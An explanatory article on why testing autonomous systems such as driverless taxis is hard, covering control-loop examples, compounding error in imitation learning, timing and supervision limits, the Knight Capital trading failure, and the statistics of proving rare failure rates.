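# Testing autonomous systems at scale: why decision frequency, deployment size and decision levels call for new tools

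## What control engineering already tests, and what it relies on

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and some software agents. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) compared 45 papers with the views of people who build and test these systems and found no universal definition. Its interviewees disagreed over whether a system that follows fixed rules counts as autonomous. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) uses a narrower definition than the one above, classing thermostats and lifts as merely automated because they pursue very simple goals by a fixed policy. The broader definition is more useful for discussing testing because it puts simple and complicated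 machines on one scale.

A driverless taxi illustrates the other basic terms. To carry a passenger across a town, it picks a route, manoeuvres along that route, such as overtaking a parked van, and, several times a second, a steering command. Each layer of choice is a decision level, and each works within what the layer above has chosen. The controller is the part that turns a desired motion into commands and uses feedback to correct them. The taxi drives in a closed loop, because each steering command moves the car and so changes the situation that the next command must deal with. Its operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work, for example certain streets of one city, below 50 km/h and without snow. The system under test is whatever engineers are testing, either the whole taxi or one of its parts.

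Engineers also distinguish between verification, validation and testing. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation checks that the specification describes what people need. Testing means running the system to find out how it behaves, and it can provide evidence for either. A cruise control that holds 110 km/h to the nearest km/h passes verification against the requirement "hold the set speed". If it also holds 110 km/h towards a queue of stopped cars, and the driver isn't expected to brake, the specification is at fault, which only validation can reveal.

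### Cruise control as a worked example

Cruise control keeps a car at a set speed by adjusting the throttle. Drivers could buy it from 1958, as an option on the Chrysler Imperial, according to Caltech's *Cruise control*, a page of course material. Control engineers like to teach with it because the physics fits on one line. The car's acceleration is the engine's force minus gravity, rolling friction and air drag, all divided by the car's mass. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, reduce this to a linear equation:

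dx/dt = −0.01x + 1.32w − 9.8θ

Here x is the car's speed above or below 20 m/s, and θ is the slope of the road in radians. The throttle runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and w is the opening beyond the 0.17 that holds 20 m/s on a level road. The usual controller sets the throttle by

w = −kp·x − ki·z

where z is the running total of the speed error over time, and kp and ki are two constants, or gains, that the engineer chooses. The first term corrects the present error. The second removes any error that persists: on a hill, z goes on changing for as long as x differs from zero, so the car can only settle at the set speed.

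This closed loop has two state variables, x and z. Together with the slope of the road, they fix everything that the model car will do next. Whether a disturbance dies away depends on a polynomial that follows from the two equations:

s² + (0.01 + 1.32kp)s + 1.32ki

If both coefficients are positive, the speed always returns to its set value. The coefficients also determine how fast it returns and whether it overshoots, so the engineer can choose the behaviour first and calculate the gains from it. In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) simulated a car with gains kp = 0.5 and ki = 0.1 meeting a 4° hill. Its speed fell by less than 1 m/s and was back at the set value after 20 seconds.

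One such run also tells engineers what would happen on hills that nobody simulated, because the equation is linear and a hill half as steep produces half the drop in speed. Murray and Åström repeated the run for cars of 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 kg. Three runs are enough only because the algebra covers the masses in between, since a heavier car lowers the figure 1.32 but cannot make it negative. In Caltech's version the mass varies threefold, and the car still reaches a new set speed within about five seconds.

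With the model and a pocket calculator, an engineer can also predict a fault and roughly where it will occur, then focus tests there. Holding speed on a slope takes an extra throttle opening of 9.8θ/1.32, or about 0.52 on a 4° hill and 0.78 on a 6° hill. Adding the 0.17 needed on level road brings the 6° hill to about 0.95 of full throttle, which leaves almost nothing to regain lost speed. When Åström and Murray simulated this case, the throttle hit its limit, the running total z kept growing, and the car overshot its set speed and did not settle until about 35 seconds after the hill began. The remedy is an extra correction that stops z from growing while the throttle is at its limit.

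### From the equations to the finished product

In the linear model, any positive gains give a stable loop, because the model assumes that the engine's force follows the throttle instantly. Real engines lag, which makes the loop less stable. Åström and Murray show the effect of lags with a standard example, a process made of three equal lags in a row under a controller that has only the kp term. The process settles 50% short of its target at a gain of 1, 33% short at 2, and 17% short at 5. The response also swings more with each increase, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. A gain of 2 could therefore be multiplied by 4 before the loop became unstable, but a gain of 5 by only 1.6. This factor is the gain margin. It is one kind of stability margin, a measure of how far the real machine can depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable. Margins protect against errors that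 the designer cannot list one by one, as long as those errors are modest.

Once engineers have a design, they test it with random simulation, called the Monte Carlo method. They specify how the disturbances vary (the gradients of real roads, the number of passengers, gusts of wind, noise in the speed sensor), draw thousands of random combinations, simulate each one, and count how many runs violate a requirement. If 100 runs out of 10,000 do, the estimated failure rate is 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how completely the engineers listed the disturbances and how realistic their assigned frequencies are.

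In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the electronic unit that will go into a car to a computer that imitates the rest of the car in real time. The unit receives simulated speed signals and sends out real throttle commands. This catches faults that equations of motion leave out, such as a late message, a rounding error or a wrongly scaled sensor. Moving from simulation to hardware turns up surprises. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements on matters such as collision avoidance and contact force. Trials on a physical test rig revealed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

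Finally, testers go through the specification requirement by requirement. Industry standards such as ISO 26262, on the functional safety of road vehicles, organise this work by the V-model. Engineers work down the V by breaking the requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts, then work back up by testing the parts, assemblies of parts and finally the vehicle. A cruise control might have to recover from a 4° hill within 20 seconds, release the throttle when the driver brakes, and refuse to engage below a certain speed. Each requirement gets its own test, and testing is complete when every requirement has passed.

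### What these methods rely on

Cruise control suits these methods because it has few variables, a physical model that predicts its behaviour, a specification that covers nearly the whole job, and a driver who takes over in situations the specification leaves out.

The driver is the easiest of these to overlook because he does not appear in any equation. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, discusses two crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire engine at 60 miles per hour. When the car was moving, its radar raised many false alarms for stationary objects. To prevent needless and possibly dangerous stops, the designers had Autopilot ignore these signals and relied on the driver to avoid stationary obstacles.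 Sparrow and colleagues wrote before federal investigators had finished and relied partly on news reports, but they thought the system had probably behaved as intended. If so, it would have passed a test that checked each requirement in turn.

When a vehicle has no driver, its specification has to cover everything the driver used to handle. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats this as a transfer of safety responsibility from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It also warns that the requirements testers receive for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. The guidebook does not cover simple automatic systems without complex rules.

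Automated parking involves much more to test when the driver is absent. Sparrow and colleagues count hands-free parallel parking, with a driver in the seat, among the functions that ordinary tests can handle. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, consider a robot that parks cars for their owners, and note that a customer could fairly ask whether it will notice a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under a parked car, and what it will do then. The geometry of the manoeuvre is much the same in both cases, but without a driver the list of things the machine must get right is open-ended.

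### The number of dimensions

Testing every combination of ten values each of speed, slope and mass takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 runs, which a computer can finish in an afternoon. With twenty quantities instead of three, it takes 10²⁰ runs, and a computer that finished a million every second would need about three million years. Engineers call the set of all combinations the state space, and the number of quantities its dimension.

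Sparrow and colleagues base their argument on this growth. Anti-lock brakes decide whether to pump by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold. They argue that such systems, including smart cruise control, pose no new testing problem. As designers add sensors, combine their signals and automate steering as well as braking, the dimension rises until exhaustive testing becomes impossible.

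Testers can usually manage without trying every combination, because statistical designs let them spread a limited number of tests over a large space. Sparrow and colleagues argue that sampling fails too, for two reasons. The response of a complex autonomous system is highly nonlinear, so a pass at one point is weak evidence about the points near it. And nobody knows how often each combination will occur in service, so there is no distribution to sample from. The argument depends largely on the nonlinearity. A linear system with a hundred state variables would still be testable, because its response to any mixture of disturbances is the sum of its responses to each one. With a driverless car, a slight change in the light may make the car mistake a pedestrian for a plastic bag and choose a different manoeuvre.

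Their paper argues from general principles and reports no experiment showing where ordinary testing stops working. They are more optimistic about testing than the size of the state space might lead one to expect. They recommend searching that space for trouble spots instead of trying to cover it, and recording what happens inside the system so that testers can tell whether it misperceived the scene, reasoned badly about it or chose the wrong action. As a precedent, they cite the US military, which fields systems containing explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, or one in ten million. No feasible number of tests could demonstrate a probability that low. But such analyses need a trustworthy model of the system, and whether anyone can build one for an autonomous system is disputed.

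### Models, learning and the missing specification

David Harel, Assaf Marron and Joseph Sifakis, computer scientists who have long worked on formal methods, have argued in a series of papers that the established approach will not extend that far. In 2019 Harel and colleagues gave unpredictability as the main reason. Developers control little of the world the system will work in, new kinds of objects and events keep appearing there, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Developers will fail to foresee some situations, lack an adequate language for specifying others, and be able to describe still others well enough without knowing what the system should do.

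Sifakis and Harel argued more sharply in 2023 that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based techniques, and that designs relying wholly on machine learning are not trustworthy enough. They first object to the V-model, which assumes that engineers know the requirements at the outset and can divide them among the components. Sifakis and Harel consider this unrealistic even for many complex systems that are not autonomous. Conventional risk analysis has a similar weakness, since it involves listing hazards and designing a defence against each. They cite one catalogue for autonomous vehicles that lists 176 types of hazard. Testers of ordinary software can measure what share of the code their tests have exercised, but autonomous systems have no agreed equivalent.

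The alternative is to train one neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers then do not have to write rules for every situation, but they cannot explain the network's decisions, and Sifakis and Harel know of no rigorous technique for validating it. Sifakis and Harel favour a hybrid in which learned components interpret the scene and model-based components make the decisions. In their design, a separate program checks for violations and a simpler trusted system is ready to take over. They see simulation and testing as the only realistic way to validate the whole system.

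"Defeated" is a strong word for what they show. They say established control theory can usually handle short-term goals, such as following a planned path or keeping a safe distance. They place the greatest difficulty one level up, in manoeuvres such as overtaking and crossing junctions, where safety matters and the behaviour of other road users is uncertain. They also accept that a narrow operating domain helps a great deal, because a car confined to mapped streets meets far fewer kinds of situation. Similarly, in *IDDMBSE* (2026), engineers at the University of Maryland argue that model-based engineering does not scale to autonomy on its own, and propose keeping it but adding data-driven methods to each step.

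Harel and colleagues state explicitly that many of the same challenges would remain even if every open problem in machine learning were solved, or if designers went back to conventional programming throughout. Someone would still have to specify what even a perfectly transparent controller should do about the child in the back seat.

Three features of autonomous systems also make the established methods less adequate. When a system makes many small choices every second in a closed loop, errors can compound before a person can intervene. When thousands of copies run the same software, failures too rare to appear in any pre-release test occur regularly, and one defect can affect every copy. When several decision levels depend on each other, the whole system can behave dangerously even if each level meets its own specification.

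## Decision frequency: many small choices and little time to intervene

A driverless taxi that picks a steering command ten times a second makes 12,000 such decisions in a 20-minute trip. If each decision fails with probability p, and the failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000 per decision, about 70% of trips would contain a failure. p would have to be about 8 in 100 million for 99.9% of trips to be free of failure. The same formula gives a simple first explanation of why AI agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools, succeed less often on longer tasks.

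Real errors are seldom independent. If low sun hides a cyclist from the camera in one image, it will probably do so in the next, a tenth of a second later. Suppose errors persist in two-second blocks, so that the 20 decisions in a block are either all correct or all wrong. The trip then has 600 independent chances to fail instead of 12,000, and the tolerable failure rate per block is about 1.7 in a million. The tolerable share of wrong decisions is the same, which is twenty times higher than before. But each failure now lasts two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres, so independence is a poor assumption for judging how much harm each failure will do. It is still a cautious assumption for counting failed trips, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed n × p, however the errors are related.

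Neither figure can be calculated from the accuracy of single decisions. Developers usually measure that accuracy by giving the software recorded images and comparing its answers with the correct ones. A score of 99.9% means 12 wrong decisions per trip. If these are scattered, the car travels 1.4 metres on each before a new command can correct it. If they are consecutive, it travels 17 metres on wrong information with the same score. What counts as a decision is also unclear. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a machine already decides, while it perceives, whether a sensor signal is an object, what kind of object it is, and how many objects there are. One steering command may depend on many such judgements.

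There is a further difficulty with recorded images, which is that they come from trips that somebody else drove.

### How one mistake leads to others

In imitation learning, engineers train a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, on recordings of an expert such as a human driver. The recordings contain only the states that the expert visited. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so their recordings hold few examples of how to steer back from it. If the car drifts 30 cm, the policy has little training data for its new position and is more likely to make another mistake. The car may then drift further, a process called compounding error.

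Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on it. Let ε be the probability that the policy differs from the expert on one decision, measured on the expert's own states, and let a wrong decision cost at most 1. Over T decisions, the policy's expected extra cost is at most

T²ε

At each of T decisions, the policy has probability ε of leaving the expert's path. Once it has left, it may get all the remaining decisions wrong, which could be up to T of them. The bound can't be improved in general, because for some problems the number of wrong decisions does grow with the square of T.

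If the taxi's ε is 1 in 10,000, multiplying ε by the number of decisions predicts 1.2 mistakes per trip. The quadratic bound is 14,400 mistakes, which is more than the number of decisions in the trip, so a test score of 99.99% on recorded driving guarantees nothing about the whole trip.

A better bound is available when ε is the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that the extra cost is then at most

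uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always recover within a few steps, u is a small number, and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the trip. With u = 5, the taxi's bound falls from 14,400 to 6. If a single action can ruin the rest of the trip, as driving off a bridge would, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

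Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. Engineers run the partly trained policy, ask the expert what he would have done in each state it reached, add those answers to the training data, train again and repeat. They tested it on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. The controller updated the steering five times a second. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds, each adding one lap of data.

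In *Super Mario Bros.*, the policy that learned only from expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed the character standing right next to one. A tester who scored the policy on those recordings would therefore have missed the fault.

### Continuous actions

These bounds treat a decision as simply right or wrong, which suits pressing a button but not turning a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a policy can come arbitrarily close to the expert's action and still almost never match it exactly. The right-or-wrong measure then gives ε = 1, which makes the bound T²ε uninformative. The outcome depends instead on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

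Their main result concerns problems that look easy because the system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. They prove that for some families of such problems, any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy will do badly on at least one problem. Its error in operation grows at least in proportion to 1.05 to the power H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. At that rate, an error doubles about every 14 steps and is about 130 times larger after 100.

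The proof involves two systems and two experts. Each expert stabilises one system but would destabilise the other, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert badly. A learner that copies the expert closely risks using one expert's commands on the other expert's system. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, sending no commands or random ones gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy they tried.

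This is a worst case, and the figure 1.05 comes from a mathematical construction, not an actual vehicle. Simchowitz and colleagues also list ways to avoid exponential growth of error, such as using recordings that cover a wide enough spread of states, or policies that commit to several actions at a time. But they prove that if the system may be unstable when left alone, no method restricted to expert recordings can avoid such growth on every problem. Training on the learner's own states can help there too. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that, in a model of an unstable plasma, such training reduces the growth of error from exponential to polynomial if the learned controller is sufficiently regular.

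For a tester, the most useful way to write this down may be the one in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026), which bounds the distance between the learner's path and the expert's by two quantities. One is the policy's error on the expert's path. The other is an amplification gain,

(Lₐ/β)(e^(βt) − 1)

where t is time and Lₐ and β are constants. Scoring a policy on recorded data measures only its error on the expert's path. The gain comes from the interaction between the policy and its surroundings, and it grows with time.

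### When feedback corrects errors

A control engineer will object that feedback has the opposite effect. Feedback brought the cruise control back to its set speed on the 4° hill, so a controller that decides more often should recover sooner.

A one-line model shows when that is true. Let e be the taxi's distance from the centre of its lane, and let each decision multiply the existing offset by a and add a new error d:

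e(next) = a·e + d

Suppose d is never more than 1 cm. If a = 0.9, each decision removes a tenth of the offset, so the offset can never exceed 10 cm, however many decisions the taxi makes. If each new error is 1 cm, randomly to the left or right, the typical offset is a little over 2 cm. It approaches 10 cm only if the errors keep going in the same direction, as they would with a badly aligned camera. If a = 1.05, errors of 1 cm in one direction add up to 26 metres after 100 decisions, which take ten seconds.

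So the engineer is right when the closed loop is stable and the errors do not persist. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that if the system is stable under the learned policy, the policy's error in operation is at most a fixed multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long the run. But a system that is stable under the expert may be unstable under the learned policy, and a designer who doesn't know the system's dynamics cannot rule this out in advance.

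Frequent feedback can itself make errors grow. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse action chunking, a common practice in robotics in which the policy chooses a sequence of actions and carries them all out before taking a new observation. If the system is stable when left alone, a long enough chunk gives earlier errors time to die away before the policy can react badly to them. Many robots have this stability because a simple, fast lower-level controller holds each joint or gripper at the position the policy specifies.

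For systems without that stability, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include the expert's recoveries. In a simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods like DAgger, without having to query the expert repeatedly.

Researchers can measure whether robots operate in stable conditions. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a nut on a peg. At each of many states, he changed one action slightly, by about as much as the policy's usual error. He then tracked whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank over the next steps, usually 24, both when the robot carried on with its planned actions and when the policy replanned at every step.

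In most states, the change in the deviation was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage, which was rare, and replanning seldom turned growth into clear shrinkage. The growth was often modest, and in human demonstrations of three tasks the median works out at roughly 24% to 50% over 24 steps. Goyal also found that short measurements can exaggerate the longer trend, because most of the growth comes early. The study is a single-author preprint about simulated robot arms, so it does not show that errors usually grow out of control, but it does suggest that testers should not assume feedback will remove them.

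### Deadlines, delays and human supervision

All of this assumes that each decision arrives on time. At ten decisions a second, the taxi has 100 milliseconds to read its sensors, interpret the scene, choose an action and send the command. The longest computing time matters more than the average. If the software normally takes 60 milliseconds but needs 150 when the street is crowded, it will miss the deadline in the hardest scenes.

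Late commands also make the loop less stable, as engine lag does in cruise control. Suppose a controller removes an error x at a rate k, but works from a measurement that is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

The error dies away only if the correction rate k multiplied by the delay τ is below about 1.57. A controller with k = 5 per second would remove 63% of an error every 0.2 seconds if it had no delay. With a delay of more than 0.31 seconds, it corrects errors that have already changed and overshoots by more each time. A higher k lowers the maximum delay, so an engineer who raises k also has to check how old the controller's information is.

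People cannot check decisions as fast as the computer makes them. Someone who spent one second on each of the taxi's 12,000 steering commands would need three hours and 20 minutes to check a 20-minute trip. A supervisor can at best watch the outcome and step in when it looks wrong. If noticing and reacting takes two seconds, the taxi issues another 20 commands in that time. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machine decisions may in some circumstances be too fast or too remote for adequate human oversight. Having a person on board does not guarantee safety either, and they mention an Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian at night with a safety driver inside.

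### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A well-documented case of an automated system acting faster than its supervisors could stop it comes from the stock market. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. These details come from findings by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight neither admitted nor denied (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

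The router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter tracked how many shares the router had bought or sold and stopped the router when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

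In late July 2012 a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded.

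The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

In control terms, the router had lost its feedback. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The errors were also persistent, since every flagged order that reached the eighth server failed in the same way. A failure rate averaged over earlier orders would not have helped predict what happened.

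Knight's staff had opportunities to intervene. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms, did not display account limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the position was building had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders.

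The router stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. The failure was therefore one of procedure as much as of testing. The router followed fixed rules and did not learn. The loss was so large because it built up quickly, averaging about $10 million a minute while people were still working out what was wrong. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

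### Testing the whole loop

When testers replay a recorded drive, the software chooses actions, but the recorded car still follows its original path. Such a test can find many faults with little effort, but it can't show where the software's own choices would have led. To see that, testers have to let the software drive the whole trip in a closed loop, in simulation or on the road. The US Department of Defense guidebook treats the absence of a human in continuous control as a key challenge of testing because the machine has to go through the whole cycle of observing, orienting itself, deciding and acting on its own, across a wide range of conditions.

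The timing also has to be realistic. Many simulators can pause the simulated world until the software has made a decision, so no decision is ever late. A test for delays needs a clock that keeps running, the computer that will go into the vehicle, and scenes busy enough to overload that computer.

Testers can also introduce errors deliberately. Goyal's method of altering one action and watching what follows would show whether a system recovers from small mistakes, without waiting for it to make one. Testers can introduce larger faults in the same way to test the people or programs that are supposed to stop them. If Knight had deliberately set off a runaway order in a trial, with its usual staff and monitoring tools in place, it would have measured how much the router could trade before anyone disconnected it.

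Closed-loop runs provide little evidence for the time they take. A 20-minute recording yields 12,000 decisions to score, while a closed-loop run of the same length shows only whether one trip went well. A taxi that meets the 99.9% target fails, on average, only once in a thousand such runs. The simulated pedestrians and drivers also have to react realistically throughout each run, because errors in their behaviour can compound too.

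## Deployment size: why rare failures escape testing before release

Suppose the driverless taxi completes 1,000 closed-loop test trips without a failure. This is weak evidence that it meets the target of at most one failed trip in a thousand, because a taxi with a failure rate of exactly one trip in a thousand would still have a 37% chance of doing the same.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

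Exposure is the amount of operation over which testers count failures, measured in trips, miles, hours or decisions. As with the taxi's steering decisions, if failures are independent and have probability r per unit, the chance of getting through n units without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence choose n so that this chance is 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The taxi has to complete about 3,000 trips without a failure. For 50% confidence the 3 becomes 0.7, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 4.7/r trips in all if the taxi fails once during the test, and about 6.3/r if it fails twice.

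The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of r or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. The probability that this taxi's rate is below r also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test, so passing does not make that probability 95%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND Corporation, applied the formula to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years. Testing for less serious events takes much less driving. If it injured nobody, the same fleet could show after 3.9 million miles, or two months, that it does no worse than the human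 rate of reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles).

### Showing an improvement over human drivers

The 275 million miles are a best case, because a car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over that distance and would pass the test only one time in 20. A car would have to be about 13 times safer than human drivers to have an 80% chance of passing.

A more realistic test allows for some deaths and asks whether there are fewer than human drivers would have caused. Kalra and Paddock give the distance as

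n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the car's true rate. The figure 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the car is 20% safer than human drivers, it has to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the 100-car fleet about 500 years. If it is 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles. Larger improvements are easier to detect. For a car that halves the death rate, the formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, although it is only approximate there because so few deaths would occur.

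Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic because the calculations treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. The actual rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock knew of no driverless fleet as large as 100 cars. By the end of June 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five American cities and was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace a fleet covers 275 million miles in just over 16 months. Waymo's total already exceeds the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries, but 11 billion miles would still take more than half a century. The people who approved the first trips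 without a driver had none of this mileage as evidence.

### The curse of rarity

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study the testing of driverless cars, call this problem the "curse of rarity". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that dangerous events are so rare that testers would need billions of miles to collect enough of them, which makes testing by mileage impractical even in simulation.

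The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures testers see. To estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, they need to see about 96 failures. If a car fails r times per mile on average, that takes about 96/r miles of driving, or 8.8 billion miles for the death rate of human drivers. If engineers make the car ten times safer, estimating its new failure rate with the same precision takes ten times as much driving.

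Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles of driving by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). That is about enough to estimate the death rate of one version of the software once, if the rate is near the human one and simulated traffic produces fatal situations as often as real traffic does. Nearly all of those miles would be uneventful. Importance sampling reduces the number of uneventful miles by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic, then weighting the results to recover the true rate.

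Crashes are also rare in training data. Human drivers have about two reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, a million miles of recorded driving gives engineers very few examples for training a car to avoid crashes.

Rare failures can happen in ordinary situations. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Testers who look only for unusual events would miss these failures.

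### From the test to the fleet

A failure that occurs on average once per 10 million miles has a 90% chance of not appearing in a one-million-mile test. Waymo's fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week, so it would encounter such a failure about every 18 days. A fleet driving 6 million miles a week would encounter it about every 12 days. The failure occurs more often than in the test because the fleet drives more miles, even though the software and its failure rate per mile are the same.

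Complicated software probably has many such defects. Suppose there are 20, each of which causes a failure once per 10 million miles. The million-mile test reveals about two of them, and the engineers fix both. Every car still carries the other 18, and in a fleet of Waymo's size, one of them causes a failure about once a day.

Testers also have to choose a unit of exposure that fits the harm they are measuring. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Those miles endanger pedestrians and other drivers as much as any others, but provide no evidence about how well the cars protect passengers.

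### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard than cars. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for systems on civil airliners. They do not find this unreasonable. At that rate, a single critical system gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has more than one critical system.

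In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA Langley engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement. They took a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. With one copy of the system running, the first failure would take 1.1 million years on average to appear. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years. Human drivers averaging 25 mph cause one death per 3.7 million hours, about 2,700 times as often. A large road fleet can therefore eventually accumulate enough hours to check a human-level death rate, but no aircraft test can run long enough to check the standard for flight software.

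Frequent decisions make the requirement even harder. A flight computer that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so it may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and testers could run it at ten inputs a second, the same standard would take 1.3 years to check. They doubt this helps in practice, because systems that receive inputs slowly usually take longer to process each one.

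Engineers have tried to shorten the test by extrapolating. They test a program, fix each fault as it appears, and fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, reaching the aviation standard would require removing 23 faults, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

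Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so fixing them helps less. In their data from a command and control system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

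Redundancy is another possible shortcut. Three teams write the same program separately, and the machine acts on the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer. Redundancy can still make software more reliable, but testers have to measure how often the versions fail together to know by how much. For a system this reliable, that takes as long as testing a single program.

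### What a clean record can support

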